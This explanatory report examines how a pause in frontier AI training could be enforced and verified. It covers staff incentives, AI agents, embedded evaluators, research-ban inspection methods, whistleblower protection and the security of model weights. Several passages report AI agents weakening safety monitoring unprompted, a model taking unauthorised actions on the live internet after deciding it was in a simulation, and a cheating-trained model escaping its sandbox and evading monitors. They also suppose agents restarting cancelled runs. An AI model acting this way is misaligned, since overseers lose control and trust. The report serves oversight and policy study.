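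Moving staff to other work makes the order easier to keep, because a pretraining team with nothing to do may well go back to pretraining. In the spring, Anthropic sent about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and moved some researchers out of pretraining and reinforcement learning. Each team had to meet strict criteria before it could go back, and most had done so by early summer. That worked well for a temporary effort with a clear goal. Under a pause of unknown length, a lab would have to decide whether to reassign its training specialists temporarily or permanently.

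### Exceptions and restarts

Even a strict stop would need exceptions, because the lab would still have to run safety tests, fix security holes and keep its services working. The partial stops of 2026 show how labs have handled the related problem of deciding when work may resume.

| Lab and date | What stopped | For how long | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, April | All changes to the environments used in reinforcement learning | About a month | New certification for each repaired environment |
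| Anthropic, after the July incidents | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | New monitoring or a manual review |
| OpenAI, August | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks | A period fixed in advance |
| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Progress that satisfies the company |

In the best documented case, the April freeze, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments because it was producing them faster than it could check them. An environment is a set of tasks together with the program that scores a model's attempts at them. Anthropic rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or scoring that a model could cheat. It returned these to use only after repairing them. However, human reviewers wrongly dismissed some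 automated warnings as false alarms, and flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may have had too much to check. During a pause, they would also face pressure from colleagues who badly wanted their approval.

An exception procedure should therefore not depend on one reviewer's patience. A reasonable version would require a written request stating the purpose, number of chips and end date, and approval from someone outside the team. The scheduler would stop the job on that date. Neither the team nor its agents could edit the record of requests and decisions, so a later reader could check whether "safety testing" had become the lab's largest use of compute.

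Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that OpenAI's new monitoring tools are designed to alert its safety and security teams within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and to pause the activity automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. The activity therefore stops if people are asleep, busy or unable to agree. In most of a lab's other systems, a run continues by default until someone ends it.

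A lab can also restart training gradually. When Anthropic resumed most of its reinforcement learning after the summer's incidents, it kept some high-risk environments closed until it had reviewed them by hand or updated its monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit for AI standards, told Nolan that these pauses were a good first step but "ad hoc". He wanted labs to slow down in ways that others could predict and verify.

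### Why staff might not comply

The obvious reason is money, because lab employees receive much of their pay in shares and a long halt that let competitors catch up could cost them a great deal. Some Anthropic employees sold part of their holdings to private investors before the company went public, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, so they have less to lose. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic Co-Founders Pledge to Donate 80% of Wealth as AI Risks Mount* reports that Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth and that some staff have also committed shares to charity. These pledges weaken the personal motive, but the charities will still receive more if the share price is higher.

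Belief in the mission could be harder to deal with than greed. Amodei's case for Anthropic is that a careful company can pull others towards better practices, especially when it is in the lead. An employee who accepts this argument might think a halt would hand the lead to someone worse, and could break the rules with a clear conscience. The same belief also encourages compliance. Amodei says many recruits join because of one of Anthropic's responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Those recruits might leave a lab if they caught it cheating on a pause.

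Competitors can make offers to frustrated staff. If only one lab has stopped, a pretraining specialist can do the same work at another lab and bring considerable know-how along. A pause that binds every lab in the country removes most of these offers, but not those from abroad. Staff can also threaten to leave together. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within a week. That dispute was not about a pause, but any board that ordered an unpopular one would know that its staff could make the same threat.

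Some people would break the rule without meaning to. An engineer who makes models run faster cuts the cost of serving customers, but also lets the lab run more training attempts in a day, because reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model and scoring its output. The engineer may not know whether this work is forbidden, and the manager has a reason not to ask. A lab could reduce the problem by publishing worked examples and ruling quickly on doubtful cases, with the rulings recorded in the same log as the exceptions.

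There is good evidence that many lab staff want the field to slow down, or at least to be able to. 1,386 of them signed the *Pacing the Frontier* statement, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies within hours of its publication, according to Nolan. The signatories are a minority of the labs' workforce, and they did not ask for an order to stop. Still, the statement suggests that if a pause applied to everyone, a lab would find plenty of willing staff, including some who would report colleagues for carrying on.

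### AI agents as part of the workforce

A stop order that reached every employee but no AI agents would miss most of the hours worked at Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. With 5,000 employees, that would equal the hours of 30,000 full-time workers, though an agent's hour is not equivalent to a person's. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code the company merges into production, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls that figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", The State of AI reports.

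Reassigning 100 researchers may therefore remove less capacity than it seems to, because the colleagues who stay can run more agents. The agents are also good at the work a pause would forbid. On Anthropic's internal test of how much a model can speed up training code, Claude Opus 4 achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026. A lab that moves people off capability research also has to cut the compute that their agents use.

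In some ways agents are easier to stop than people. They own no shares and get no offers from competitors, and an administrator can cancel their credentials in seconds. The harder problem is the agents that a lab keeps running for permitted work. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, though nobody had told them to do that. An agent assigned to keep a cluster busy might similarly restart a cancelled run or raise a quota that was blocking its task.

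Telling agents about the pause would help, but they might misread the order. During a British government test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. It correctly concluded that publishing a certain software package would be a real attack if its environment were real, but then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation", according to Anthropic's account, quoted in a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman. A model that can make this mistake could also conclude that a stop order was a test, or that it applied to some other project. According to the letter, the earliest of Anthropic's incidents, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, and the company began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

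Whether AI agents would obey an order to stop seems to depend a lot on how the lab trained them. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that rewarded cheating, then put it in simulated versions of the summer's incidents. The model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring in order to cheat on a task. None of Anthropic's publicly available models that took the same cybersecurity tests behaved as badly. The experiment shows what can happen when a model has learned to put a high score above everything else, and a pause would be one more obstacle to that score. But the experiment doesn't measure how often an ordinary agent would ignore an order to stop.

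The lab has to build the limits into the systems its agents use, rather than rely on people to read what the agents write. Wilmers and colleagues found that reading all of their agents' output would take even non-technical employees half their working week. The scheduler must refuse a forbidden job whoever submits it, and no agent can hold credentials that could change the scheduler, the monitors or the log. Anthropic already uses a classifier, a small model trained to recognise one kind of behaviour, that blocks an attempt to escape a test environment before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also advises outside testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that there is no internet. An order to pause should likewise state plainly which work is off limits.

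### Whether shareholders could force a restart

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, the most of any initial public offering on record. Eleven days later it announced the delay. If investors had wanted to overrule the decision, they would not have had the votes. The company set out who controls it in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026):

- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects and can remove a majority of the board.
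- A single Class F share, which belongs to a company owned by the seven founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors.
- The Class A shares that the public buys have one vote each. Even if all their holders voted together, they would lose to the founders.
- Employees other than the founders hold Class E shares, which vote only on a few matters.

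Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If he is right, Anthropic's leaders and staff are the people best placed to force a restart against the board's wishes. Voting power has little to do with ownership. The Class F share carries no right to profits, and Amodei owned only about 2% of Anthropic in August, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

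Shareholders could also sue. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people affected by its conduct, and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law lets shareholders with large enough holdings sue over that balance, but it gives directors wide discretion as long as they are informed and have no personal stake. Investors could hardly claim that a safety delay surprised them, because Anthropic had warned them that its technology might pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*).

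The remaining source of pressure is financial. On the day Anthropic announced that it would slow down, its shares rose by $14.57, or 15.9%, to $106.45. An employee with 10,000 shares gained about $146,000. Investors were evidently not alarmed by a six-week delay, but a one-day price change is weak evidence of why they bought. They may have expected the delay to cost Anthropic little, expected regulation that would slow competitors too, or reacted to something else.

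A halt of a year or two could be harder for Anthropic to finance. Mowshowitz estimates that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing, about six times the $131 billion it had on hand before the listing. He also reads the filing as a plan to build a business on recursive self-improvement, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its competitors if it does not achieve it. A long ban on that work would undermine the plan on which Anthropic sold its shares. Investors could not overturn the ban by a vote, but they could refuse to put in more money while Anthropic still had to pay for chips.

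OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so it does not yet have to answer to public shareholders, but its private investors also expect growth. In August, before Amodei called for slower progress, The Philadelphia Inquirer was already citing reports of a 2027 listing, so safety work may not have been the only reason for the postponement.

Founder control protects a pause only if the founder wants one. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta and opposes a coordinated slowdown, so shareholders who wanted Meta to join one could not force it to.

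## How outsiders could check that a lab has stopped

If Anthropic secretly began its delayed training run before January, people outside the company would have few ways to find out. Under a coordinated pause, every lab would worry that its competitors were secretly training too. Outsiders could work inside a lab, inspect its code and records, or wait for an employee to speak up. A team from METR started working inside Anthropic in August 2026, which has provided some evidence of how much outsiders can learn.

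### What an embedded evaluator would see and do

Outside testers have usually received models only shortly before release. Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a model can do harm while its lab is using it, and that much of the danger depends on how the lab monitors and controls the model. Testing finished models would be even less useful during a pause, because a lab that broke the rules would be unlikely to submit the forbidden model.

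During a pause, evaluators would spend much of each week on bookkeeping. They would read the scheduler's log, add up the compute behind each model, including its earlier checkpoints, and compare the total with the capacity of the chips the lab owns or rents. Suppose the lab has 100,000 chips and the log accounts for 80,000. At 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per chip per day, the other 20,000 could reach MIRI's proposed limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in under a day and a half, so the evaluators would need a continuous log rather than a weekly snapshot. They would also read the code of some jobs that the lab had approved as exceptions, to see whether a "safety test" really was one, and check who had gained access to model weights and which new versions staff had begun to use. They would spend the rest of the week talking to people, preferably including some the lab had not suggested.

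Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency assign permanent teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners read internal risk reports, question managers and check whether the bank has fixed earlier problems. They have a legal right to see the bank's records, and their agencies can order changes. An evaluator embedded at a lab works there only with the lab's permission, which the lab can withdraw.

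Even legal powers don't guarantee that problems get fixed. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed in March 2023, about three times as many as similar banks. In its own review, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not made the bank fix known problems quickly enough. An evaluator who finds a forbidden training run also needs to be able to report it to someone who can stop it.

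### What Anthropic promised and what it has done

Amodei promised on 12 September that evaluators would get ongoing, employee-like access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive it. The company gave six METR employees work computers and space in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), says they have nearly the same access to tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic can still make METR remove some sensitive information.

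Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should own no shares in the company they evaluate. Anthropic began to keep its promise within five weeks, but the announcement is about assessing risk, and evaluators doing that may have no reason to count training runs. For a pause, Anthropic would have to add that task explicitly.

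### OpenAI's four assessors

Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September, but OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training rewards models for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from Apollo's two public reports, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can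 establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose its own priorities, sample the relevant checkpoints and read the monitoring records. The two organisations have also provisionally agreed on another test of OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, a company that analyses the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training. It will publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers.

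Transluce, a non-profit that studies model behaviour, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce states in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It will see the raw reasoning of several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. It is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings. This restriction would be a serious problem during a pause, because a model trained in secret would almost certainly be internal-only.

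Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme and thinks OpenAI picked credible partners, though he finds Goodfire's role close to contract work. He also argues that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors, and does not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz sees this as a retreat from Altman's stronger commitment and hopes the pilot will lead back to it.

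NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) gives details that support his view. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

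The critics are right about the pledge, but for verifying a pause, what the assessors study matters more than how much access they have. All four will study the alignment and monitoring of models that OpenAI has chosen to show them, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI is training another model.

### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is the best test so far of what outsiders can learn about a lab's speed. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR's team, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

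The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff numbers, surveys and records of AI use. A passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists metrics from pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute, benchmark scores for internal models, and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither requested nor received a chance to try the unreleased models, and that Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Even so, METR got more information than it had expected. For example, it learned when each model became available to most employees, so it could put unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

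METR's main measurement used AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR compared the rate at which the index rose in two periods:

acceleration = (points per month after October 2025) ÷ (points per month from March 2024 to October 2025) ≈ 1.9

The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, such as a different spread of task difficulty, gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models.

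From this and from evidence it could not publish, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. One employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. It is also unclear how far the result extends to open-ended work, since benchmarks can grade only well-specified tasks.

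Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR could say that the removals mattered, but readers have to trust its judgement of what was removed. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed that this made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could help other labs go faster. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

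### Whether outsiders could measure a slowdown

METR's study suggests that outsiders with good access could detect a large change in a lab's pace after many months, but could not reliably measure a small one. Even with about a year of data on the faster period, METR's estimates ranged from almost no acceleration to almost a tripling of the pace. If a lab promised to slow down by a quarter, it could miss or exceed that target and the result could still fall within that range. A six-week delay would be undetectable. Benchmarks are also becoming less useful as models approach the maximum scores.

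Access to unreleased models does help. Mowshowitz says that public models alone would support the view that there was one sudden jump and no lasting change in pace. He adds that including recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A lab could still hide a new model from this kind of analysis by limiting access to a small team, unless evaluators could see every checkpoint.

Staff impressions are a poor substitute. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how that could fit with a doubling of overall progress. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. Capabilities depend on both training compute and algorithms, so if compute grows at its old rate,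 algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms in turn require both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, then

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

and labour has to become four to nine times as productive. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because new ideas get harder to find.

By the same formula, a lab that moved half its research labour to safety work but left its experimental compute unchanged would keep √0.5, or about 71%, of its algorithmic progress. Evaluators who counted only the reassigned staff would estimate a 50% slowdown when the actual figure was about 29%.

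Outsiders would learn more from how the lab divides its compute. METR planned to check how Anthropic split its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Dean and Larsen's proposed cap on capability research would depend on this kind of check.

Even so, inside access let METR correct the public record. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR read the confidential version. According to Brinsa, that version gave a central estimate just below a doubling and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found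 it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

A full halt would be easier to check than a slowdown, because one forbidden job in the log would prove a violation. But a rival government, or a competitor that had stopped its own work, might well not accept a non-profit's word about evidence the lab had removed.

### Twenty-eight ways to check a research ban

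To enforce the research ban in MIRI's draft, inspectors would have to find ideas and small experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods for doing so, though several only prevent violations or make reports of them more likely. Scher considers three kinds of violator: secret state projects, known companies that mostly obey the law, and academics or small groups acting on their own.

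Eight of the methods are for finding or deterring secret projects.

| Method | What it could reveal | What it intrudes on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers | A project, from someone who knows about it | Very little | Someone has to take the risk |
| Intelligence on known targets | Suspicious hiring, chip rentals and messages | Private communications and finances | A capable state can hide all three |
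| Intelligence to find unknown targets | Undeclared people and data centres | The privacy of far more people | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace |
| Interviews | Forbidden work since the ban began | Researchers' time and privacy | People can lie |
| International search warrants | Notes, code and experiment records | Homes, offices and computers | A tip-off gives time to destroy evidence |
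| Orders from national leaders | Nothing directly, but they discourage participation | Very little | A leader can secretly order the opposite |
| Lie detectors | Answers worth a second look | Personal privacy | Scientists have not shown that polygraphs screen people reliably |
| Sting operations | People willing to join a project or rent it chips | The trust of innocent people too | Only those who take the bait get caught |

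The precedents for some of these checks are weaker than they look. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no state has ever demanded one.

Another twelve methods apply to labs and researchers that have declared themselves to inspectors.

| Method | What it could reveal or prevent | What it intrudes on | Main weakness |
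|---|---|---|---|
| AI review of all code | Forbidden algorithms and experiments | Trade secrets, unless only the findings leave the lab | The reviewing AI may be fooled or miss code |
| Resident auditors | Forbidden projects in daily work | Offices and meetings | A few people cannot follow thousands |
| Monitoring software | Suspicious files and programs | Nearly everything on a work computer | Staff can use other devices |
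| Secure workplaces | Attempts to avoid the monitoring | Phones, movement and home working | Costly and unpleasant for staff |
| Records on request | Work that does not match the lab's products | Selected notes, code and job logs | The lab writes the records |
| Registration of research plans | Violations by accident | Unpublished ideas | Nobody can reliably predict where research will lead |
| Review before publication | The spread of forbidden methods | Scientific openness | A secret project submits nothing |
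| Statements signed by several employees | A violation, if one of them refuses to sign | Very little | A determined cheat can find willing signatories |
| Tests for unexplained gains | Progress from a hidden source | Unreleased models | Models may notice the test, and normal gains are hard to predict |
| Training for researchers | Ignorance of the rules | Very little | It won't stop a deliberate violation |
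| Checks on chip-design software | Work on forbidden AI chips | Designers' files | Useful only if the ban covers chip research |
| Checks on chip factories | New chips with forbidden performance | Manufacturers' designs | By then the design already exists |

Like banks, American nuclear power plants have resident auditors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every plant since 1978. Scher nevertheless expects automated code review to be one of the best methods for declared labs, because it can examine all the code and pass only suspicious findings to a person. But it is hard to prove to another country that the review covered all the code.

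Five more methods apply to chips whose location inspectors already know. Inspectors could review large training runs for methods that were unpublished before the ban. A secret group might develop an algorithm on a few chips, but would reveal itself by using the algorithm on a big monitored cluster. Inspectors could also scan models' inputs and outputs for signs of forbidden research, although users can disguise their requests. They could check training data for forbidden improvements, but the techniques for proving which data a lab used are not ready. They could classify a chip's work from its power use and memory traffic, which may distinguish training from ordinary use but will rarely reveal an experiment's purpose. Finally, the chips could be restricted to running models on an approved list. The nearest precedent is copy protection for films and software, which has a poor record.

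The last three methods would keep the means of forbidden research from spreading. Governments could stop labs from training models that can do AI research, for example by limiting computer code to 5% of the training data. They could also keep the weights of such models from leaking, and protect algorithms and valuable data. The 5% limit would have worked better a few years ago, before models wrote most of Anthropic's code. Algorithms are hard to protect because an important one may be an idea small enough to remember.

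Scher warns that governments could also use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. This risk is a reason to begin with whistleblowers, interviews and signed statements, which are ready now and expose relatively little information.

### When AI does the research

Today a secret project needs both chips and people who know how to use them. Scher puts the number of researchers who matter most in the thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for a government to know who they are. He guesses that if research became illegal, total effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most people and companies would obey.

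Once AI can do the research, a violator needs only the chips and a capable model, so inspectors can no longer rely on interviewing researchers or tracking their job changes and conference attendance. Monitoring copies of a model raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people, but inspectors have to find the copies first. Scher therefore regards undeclared data centres as the hardest problem.

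Small clusters would be enough for much of the research into better algorithms. About half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, according to research that Scher cites. MIRI's draft would require clusters to register only at twice that size. Violators would eventually need more chips, because some important ideas show their value only at large scale, but by then they might already have a list of promising ideas.

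### What protects a whistleblower

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report a crime or a breach of regulations. Anthropic's delay is voluntary, so an employee who saw the run start early might have no violation to report. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. But the act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A pretraining engineer might not qualify, and one early run might not count as such a danger.

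Confidentiality agreements make it riskier for employees to report that a lab has broken a pause. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public. Federal law lets a person disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only to report a suspected violation of law. This exception would therefore protect employees who reported a breach of a legally required pause, but not of a voluntary one. Under either kind of pause, it would not cover an employee who told a journalist or, probably, an embedded evaluator.

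Employees also need a safe way to report. California's law requires large developers to run an anonymous internal channel, but an employee who thinks the leadership is cheating may not want to use it. Scher proposes secure outside channels that allow anonymous reports. An evaluator's terms can easily undermine such a channel. Under Apollo's rule about unapproved employees, a nervous employee would learn that OpenAI had to be told about the approach before any real conversation. Anonymity also offers little protection when only a few people know the secret.

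Rewards could help offset whistleblowers' financial loss. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Under a similar scheme for a pause, a $100 million fine would bring the whistleblower $10–30 million. By comparison, 10,000 Anthropic shares were worth about $1.1 million after the announcement of the delay. The SEC's programme might already apply if a lab misled investors about a pause, but it does not cover breaking the pause itself. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families, which would matter more to someone in a secret state project.

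### How the chance of a report grows with the number who know

Suppose that *n* people know about a violation and that each has the same chance *p* of reporting it within a year. If their decisions are independent, the chance of at least one report is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If, for illustration, each person involved independently had a 1% chance of reporting a secret training run within a year, the chance of at least one report would be about 10% with ten people and 63% with a hundred. With five hundred, a report would be almost certain. On these assumptions, a full pretraining run involving hundreds of specialists would be hard to keep secret for a year.

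But people in one lab do not decide independently whether to report. They have the same managers, hear the same explanation of why the work is allowed, and fear the same punishment. Each may also assume that someone else will speak up. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the lab's culture keeps everyone silent, and that otherwise each person has a 2% chance of reporting. Each person's overall chance of reporting is still 1%, but the chance that anyone reports cannot exceed 50%, however many people work there.

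| People who know | Chance of a report if independent | Chance if the culture may silence everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% |
| 50 | 39% | 32% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 500 | 99% | 50% |

In the second case, the chance can never rise above 50%, however many people know. A lab can also lower *p* by choosing loyal people for the project. But the dependence can also raise the chance, because one person who speaks up may encourage others and give investigators someone to ask. Secure channels and rewards help most if they change the culture for everyone as well as persuading a few individuals.

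Automation mainly reduces *n*. If agents do most of the work, a team of ten might carry out a forbidden post-training project that once needed a hundred people. The chance that someone reports it would then fall from 63% to 10%, even if all ten decided independently.

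## Keeping model weights and training methods from leaking

Evaluators and whistleblowers can report on a lab that has paused, but they cannot track a leaked copy of its best model. Whoever holds that copy may live in a country that never joined the pause, or may ignore the rules.

### What a thief would gain

A stolen model normally loses much of its value within months because the lab that trained it soon has a better one, but it stays at the frontier for as long as a pause lasts. The thief also avoids paying for training, the most expensive step. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

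A lab can lose its training methods as well as its weights. An employee or an intruder can take the algorithms and know-how behind its models, and anyone who can buy access to a model can copy some of its abilities by distillation.

Stolen weights are the most urgent leak to prevent during a pause, because the thief can strip out the model's safeguards and start post-training the same day. Someone who takes training methods still needs data and chips, but fewer chips than before, so a hidden data centre becomes more useful. Distillation usually produces a weaker copy, so a follower needs its own research to surpass the best models from before the pause.

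Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation may also make stealing the weights more tempting, because they make it harder to use a model without safeguards in other ways. Anthropic makes this argument in its August risk report, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A pause would add to the temptation, since a company that wanted a stronger model could no longer lawfully train one.

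### RAND's five security levels

Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND interviewed about 30 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting known software flaws to bribery and armed break-ins. They defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on the kind of attacker each should be able to stop. Labs and governments now commonly use this scale.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main defences it adds |
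|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Access controls, logs, login with a second factor |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, encrypted storage, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Far fewer people with access, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
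| SL4 | Ordinary operations by leading state hackers, who can mount more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, encryption during use, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | A network with no outside connection, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that of top-secret material, eight independent layers |

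Each level includes the defences of those below it. The biggest change comes at SL4. Leading states hold stocks of software flaws that nobody else has found, so a lab defending against those states cannot rely on software alone and has to build its most important limits into hardware. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

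RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. This is hard to settle from experience because skilled state intruders often go unnoticed for years, so the absence of a known theft by a state is weak evidence that none has happened.

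### How well the labs protect their weights

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it had designed its security to protect weights against most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. It excluded state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, and "sophisticated insiders", whom it defined as people who have, or can request, access to systems that process weights. This is roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, without the hardest part of the insider problem. As ai.rud.is notes, the August report again excluded states and added that no frontier developer is currently secure against them.

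Other labs publish less. Lisa Thiergart of the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with the labs on their defences, estimates in her talk *Security* that most are finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She stresses that none of this is public, and says researchers' laptops still sometimes hold weights. In 2025, Google DeepMind recommended SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for models that can fully automate it. According to Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's current scaling policy recommends SL4 for the whole industry, including protection against insiders up to the chief executive. The labs' recommendations are therefore at least one level above what they seem to have achieved.

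The two best-known leaks of model weights came through people who had received the weights legitimately, and neither required a state's involvement. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and someone posted the weights online within about a week. In January 2024, the head of the French lab Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a version of one of its models.

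### How the defences work

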